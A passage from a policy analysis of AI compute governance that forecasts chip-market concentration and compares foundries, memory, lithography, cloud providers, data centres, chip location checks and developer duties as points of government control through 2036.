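| OpenAI's and Meta's chips | Large deliveries due in 2027 | Both on time: five or fewer designers in 2031 −10. Either cancelled: +8 |
| Designers with over 2% of the market outside China | Probably four or five | Eight or more by 2029: five or fewer designers in 2036 −15 |
| Orders for Samsung or Intel | No main AI chip from Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon | One such order by 2029: TSMC above 80% in 2031 and 2036 −10 |
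| TSMC's A14 process | On schedule for 2028 | Over a year late: TSMC above 80% in 2036 −12 |
| Rivals to EUV machines | None in volume production of leading-edge logic | Successful tests in a chipmaker's factory by 2030: single supplier in 2036 −13 |
| CXMT's wafers for HBM | 30,000 a month, with 100,000 expected by the end of 2028 | 200,000 by then: China above a fifth in 2031 +3 and in 2036 +6 |
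| A Chinese EUV machine | None in production | Working chips by 2030: China above a fifth in 2036 +13 |

A forecaster shouldn't add up the changes in a column, because some of the evidence overlaps. Strong sales at Broadcom in 2027 would also lower Nvidia's measured share for that year, so the two results together deserve only slightly more weight than Nvidia's share alone. Announcements deserve much less weight than deliveries. A new contract for 10 gigawatts should move the majority forecast by only a percentage point or two until the chips begin to arrive.

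Measurement error will matter most if Nvidia's share ends up near 50 percent. If the published estimate is 52 percent but rivals produce 10 percent more than estimated, Nvidia's true share is 49.6 percent. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures, and most of its ranges are wider than 10 percent. The question should resolve on the published central estimate, but a government shouldn't change its policy because that estimate has moved from 51 to 49 percent.

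## What could replace chip suppliers as points of control

The probabilities above imply a 55 percent chance that by 2036 a government will have to deal with six or more chip designers to reach 90 percent of new AI computing power outside China. It could make the extra agreements, or it could move its rules to the factories that make the chips, the companies that own them or the developers that use them. Each of these is a leverage point, meaning a firm, product or facility through which a government can observe, limit or set conditions on AI computing.

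### Six agreements instead of one

Suppose one supplier has 65 percent of a market, as Nvidia did in 2025, while in another market six suppliers have 15 percent each, or 90 percent together. Officials audit every supplier four times a year, and each agreement independently has a 90 percent chance of holding for the year.

| | One supplier with 65% | Six suppliers with 15% each |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 1 | 6 |
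| Audits a year | 4 | 24 |
| Chance that every agreement holds | 90% | 53% |
| Supply outside the rule if all hold | 35% | 10% |
| Supply outside the rule if one fails | 100% | 25% |

The six agreements cover more of the market, and losing one does less damage. But they take six times as much work, and there is an almost even chance that at least one fails within a year. The extra work matters because the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, already has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

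Assuming that suppliers decide independently whether to follow a rule is optimistic, because they watch one another. Suppose the buyers that a rule excludes want 10 percent of the world's chips. Selling to them would add 15 percent to the business of a supplier with 65 percent of the market (10 ÷ 65), but 67 percent to the business of a supplier with 15 percent. The small supplier has much more to gain for its size from staying outside the rule, and the others know that it can take the orders they refuse. Excluded buyers need only one willing seller, so the rule's strength depends mostly on the least cooperative supplier.

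A shortage of memory or packaging limits the damage an uncooperative supplier can do, because it has to turn away existing customers before it can serve new ones. Once capacity is plentiful, the supplier can expand to meet the demand.

### Chips that nobody sells

Rules on chip sales don't cover chips that a company makes for its own use. Google and Amazon supplied more than a quarter of new AI computing power at the end of 2025, mostly to their own data centres.

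A licensing rule for China in the Federal Register (2026) shows how sales can be a poor measure of added computing power. It limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States. Read literally, the rule lets a designer that sells a million chips to American customers export 500,000. A designer that keeps 900,000 of its million chips and sells the other 100,000 can export only 50,000, though both have added the same computing power to the United States. The miscount makes this rule stricter, but a rule that required companies to report their customers would miss the 900,000 chips the designer kept.

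Export law is broader than sales law because it also covers a company that moves its own chips abroad. But under the US rule of 19 November 2026, exports to American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries need a report instead of a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Export law also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is located.

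A government can close the gap by placing obligations on whoever installs or operates chips, regardless of who supplied them. It can also apply the rule at the foundry, since TSMC manufactures chips for Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

### Factories, memory and lithography

Akimitsu draws on a distinction by the political scientists Farrell and Newman between two kinds of power over a network. A state that controls a central point can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) or collect information about what passes through (the panopticon effect). TSMC offers both, because it knows how many wafers its customers order and what is printed on them, and it can refuse to fill their orders.

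US rules already use foundries as a point of control. A company that makes or packages an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre product unless acceptable evidence shows otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the evidence required now depends on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. A few manufacturers therefore do much of the checking, and shell companies can deceive them, as Huawei's deceived TSMC.

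AI chips are easier to identify from packaging orders than from wafer orders. Nearly every order for CoWoS packaging is for AI chips, whereas a foundry has to pick them out from a much larger number of phone and PC processors.

Inspectors can check chip designers' reported output against the sales records of the three HBM makers outside China. If a designer reports making 1 million chips with eight memory stacks each but bought 12 million stacks, an inspector should ask about the other 4 million. Some would be spares or stock, and some would have gone into faulty packages. Restricting HBM sales can also limit chip output, as Huawei's shortage shows. But advance warning of the restrictions can undo a year or more of their effect, as it did when Samsung rushed shipments to China before the 2024 controls. Designers can also switch to slower memory, as Huawei and Intel have done for some chips.

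ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, which makes it the simplest point to bargain over. The Dutch government licenses its exports, and the US government has influence because the machines contain American parts. Refusing to sell new machines would reduce chip output only after a year or more, because factories would keep using the ones they have. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would work faster. Neither measure could target only AI chips or particular data centres, because the same machines print phone and PC chips, and ASML can't tell which data centre a chip will end up in. Congress is considering wider controls on chipmaking equipment in the MATCH Act. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* reported that senators expected to add it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), along with two other bills on AI chips.

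Controls on any of these suppliers affect only chips that they have not yet made. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires old chips, the share of the installed stock made after a control begins is:

share covered after t years = 1 − 1 ÷ gᵗ

At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a control on new chips would cover 60 percent of the stock after one year and 84 percent after two. At 1.3 times a year, which is plausible for the 2030s, it would cover 23 percent after one year and 41 percent after two. The older chips would keep working in either case, and a government that wants to influence how they are used has to deal with their owners.

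### Owners and cloud companies

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership became more concentrated while Nvidia's share of new supply stayed at about 65 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's total.

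All of these hyperscalers except Meta rent out chips on a large scale. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It can also end the customer's access to chips that are already running within minutes, which no factory control can do.

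Until recently, American export law hardly covered cloud computing. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that cloud computing was outside its regulations. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014. The November rule narrows the exemption by attaching a condition to the chips. If a data centre abroad later starts providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, it needs a licence, even if its current owner was not involved in the original export. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

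The rule depends a good deal on what cloud companies know about their customers. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Mandatory reporting would be more useful to a regulator, because a company has little reason to volunteer information if it could lose a large customer by doing so.

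The main weakness of relying on hyperscalers is that they use many of the chips themselves. Checks on customers wouldn't cover the models that Google trains on its own TPUs, so Google would need an outside inspector or duties of its own as an AI developer.

The 71 percent figure may also overstate how easily a government could reach most of the world's chips. The remaining 29 percent belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms. Epoch AI puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate raises China's share to between 8 and 10 percent. As investment funds finance chips that AI developers use, owners may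 also become harder to identify, because the owner on paper may not control access.

### Data-centre sites and electricity

A government can also find computing power by looking for data centres. A site that draws 100 megawatts can run up to 78,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. Local authorities can refuse the site permits and a grid connection, or attach conditions to them. They could cut the power to a site that is already running, but that would also disconnect any hospitals, banks or other customers that rely on it.

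Small sites are much harder to find. A cluster at the November rule's threshold, about 760 H100s, draws just under 1 megawatt, which is less than many ordinary factories use. Inspectors who visit only the largest sites would therefore miss clusters well above the amount of computing power that the US government considers significant.

The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, to report their energy and water use, but not how many AI chips they have or who uses them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued final rules for regular reports. A register of AI data centres could reuse parts of either system if operators also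 had to report chip counts and major users.

### Checks built into chips

Most proposals for governing chips after a sale start with verifying the chip's location. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur were in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 37 milliseconds. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The method depends on a secret key in the chip, because otherwise a machine closer to the server could answer in its place.

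The think tank IAPS concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software-only location verification seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have since demonstrated the method on H100s. A demonstration on a few chips is weaker evidence than a trial across thousands of customers' machines, where some owners would have a reason to defeat it.

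Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways of checking a chip's location: inspections in person, by mail or by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The team simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, and in-person inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. This result depends on the range of assumptions, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. Feldgoise recommends reserving inspections to follow up suspicious results.

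The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill record on wtfvote.us. In mid-November, Congress was considering it and two other chip bills for the NDAA. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based checks. Attestations are much weaker evidence than the other two because the company vouches for itself.

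The industry disagrees publicly about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The technical objection therefore looks weak for Nvidia, though it may be stronger for a smaller designer.

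Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The added risk depends on the design. A function that only answers a timing signal gives attackers less to exploit than one that can change how the chip runs.

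Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not cover most chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which covers chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, but not chips in American data centres. The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits may give an owner time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

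The act would also give a government information but no power to withhold chips. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, nothing in the act may be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Researchers have proposed stronger functions, such as chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence, or that record how much work they have done. These functions would make it possible to control chips already installed, but buyers would have good reason to worry about who had that control.

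Built-in checks are a poor substitute for concentrated chip design because every designer has to add them. One agreement with Nvidia could put a location check in most new merchant chips. If there were ten designers, a government would need ten versions of the check, each with its own security flaws. Companies such as Google would also be checking chips that they had designed, installed and used themselves.

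### Duties on AI developers

A government can also regulate the companies that train the most capable models instead of regulating chips. There are about a dozen significant providers, going by Akimitsu's figures on the use of leading models. They know what a model can do, which foundries and power companies don't, and they can delay training or release as soon as a rule applies.

Existing laws mostly use the computing power spent on training to determine which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The 10²⁶ threshold is becoming a less reliable way to identify frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations,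 including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Developers have begun to discuss other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when a company uses more chips, so it captures progress that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan supports sharing the measure and published Anthropic's figures, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

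In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power and says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. These are voluntary steps by one company. Duties placed on developers work best when someone can check a developer's account against other records, such as a cloud company's bills or a foundry's shipments, and they don't work on a developer that nobody knows about.

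### The candidates side by side

| Leverage point | Parties | Jurisdiction | What a government can see | What it can withhold | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries and packaging | One with about 90% | Taiwan; US through export law | Designs, orders and volumes | Future chips | Months | Leaves installed chips alone |
| HBM | Three | South Korea, US | Stacks sold to each designer | Future chips with fast memory | Months | Stockpiles and slower memory |
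| EUV machines and servicing | One | Netherlands; some US reach | Where the machines are | New capacity and maintenance | Months to years | Also hits phones and PCs |
| Hyperscalers and cloud access | Five with 71% | US | Customers and chip use | Access to installed chips | Minutes to days | They are major users themselves |
| Sites and power | Hundreds | Each host country | Buildings and electricity use | Permits, connections, power | Years for new sites; hours for a power cut | Small sites are hard to find |
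| Checks built into chips | One per designer | Designer's home country | Approximate location | Nothing under the pending bill | A year or more | Every designer has to add them |
| Duties on developers | About a dozen | Mostly US and China | Training, tests and capabilities | Training and release | Days to months | Relies on honest disclosure |

The delays are rough estimates that assume the government already has the legal power to act. Passing a new law can take much longer. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Congress was still negotiating it 18 months later.

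### Better algorithms, fewer chips

Every leverage point in the table except developer duties assumes that a dangerous model needs a lot of computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers have already undermined this assumption by getting more out of fewer chips, and that they will get around any single point of control. Kaplan's account supports the first claim. He writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to recent gains in what models can do.

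A simple calculation shows how quickly this could weaken a rule. If each H100 averages 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The last column uses the threshold in the November rule.

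| Years of progress | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Time needed on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 10 years |
| 1 | 9,600 | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 3,200 | 14 months |
| 3 | 1,070 | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 120 | 16 days |

At this assumed rate, a cluster far too small to train today's leading models could train equally capable ones three years later. Slower progress would delay this but not prevent it. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to deal with many more sites and owners.

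The usual reply is that large-scale AI will still need many chips. Companies with large fleets can use the same better algorithms, so their models should stay ahead of anything a small cluster can produce. Finding those algorithms also takes a great deal of computing power, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But someone who copies a published method doesn't need that computing power, so the need for it in research does more to preserve the leaders' advantage than to protect the public from a particular dangerous ability.

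Running models takes chips too, but perhaps fewer than the reply suggests. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, one B200 running an open model with 397 billion parameters processed about 8,900 tokens a second. If eight ninths of those tokens came from prompts, the chip could write answers for about 50 users at once, at 20 tokens a second each. The 760 H100s in the threshold are equivalent to about 300 B200s, enough to serve 15,000 users at once. That would be plenty for a criminal group or a military research programme, though far too little for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

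Chip controls therefore can't keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach for good, but they can delay its spread by a few years and limit how widely someone can use it. The case for controls is stronger for the most capable models of the day and for projects that need millions of AI agents at once, since both still depend on fleets of chips that only a few companies own. Even without better algorithms, a complete halt to chip production would leave plenty of room for large-scale training, because the 20 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025 could complete nearly 700 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

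### Ranking the candidates for 2036

The best replacement depends on which of the four scenarios for 2036 happens. The ranks below are judgements about how much computing power the United States and its allies could observe or limit through each point, how few parties they would need and how soon they could act. The average weights each rank by the probability of its scenario.

| Leverage point | One designer leads (23%) | Several designers, one foundry (35%) | Factories disperse (30%) | Two large blocs (12%) | Weighted average |
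|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers and cloud access | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Duties on developers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Foundries and packaging | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| HBM | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| EUV machines and servicing | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Checks built into chips | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Sites and power | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |

If one designer still leads, a government can keep using that designer as a point of control and needs the others mainly to reach chips that have already been sold. Built-in checks rank second because one company could add them to most new chips. They would rank several places lower if the leader were Google, because Google would be verifying its own machines.

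Foundries are the best replacement for chip suppliers as a point of control if several designers share one. TSMC would then see every major design, including chips that the designers never sell. Hyperscalers are almost as good, and would be better for any rule that had to take effect within weeks.

Once chipmaking spreads to more foundries, officials would have to visit several of them, and a buyer refused by one could try another. EUV machines become more useful as a point of control, because the new foundries would probably all depend on ASML. They are still less useful than hyperscalers and developers, since a machine that ASML has already delivered can go on making chips for years.

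If chip supply split into two large blocs, American suppliers and cloud companies would have little control over China's computing power. Large computing sites would be the first alternative point of control, because each side could monitor the other's by satellite without permission. Monitoring would not stop anyone from using the chips, so limits on their use would require the two governments to agree and each to impose obligations on its own developers.

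The difference between the averages for developer duties and foundries is too small to mean much. The hyperscalers' lead is larger, but it depends on their keeping most of the world's chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to own most of the computing power they use, the hyperscalers' share could fall well below 71 percent. Developer duties would then probably rank first once factories had dispersed.
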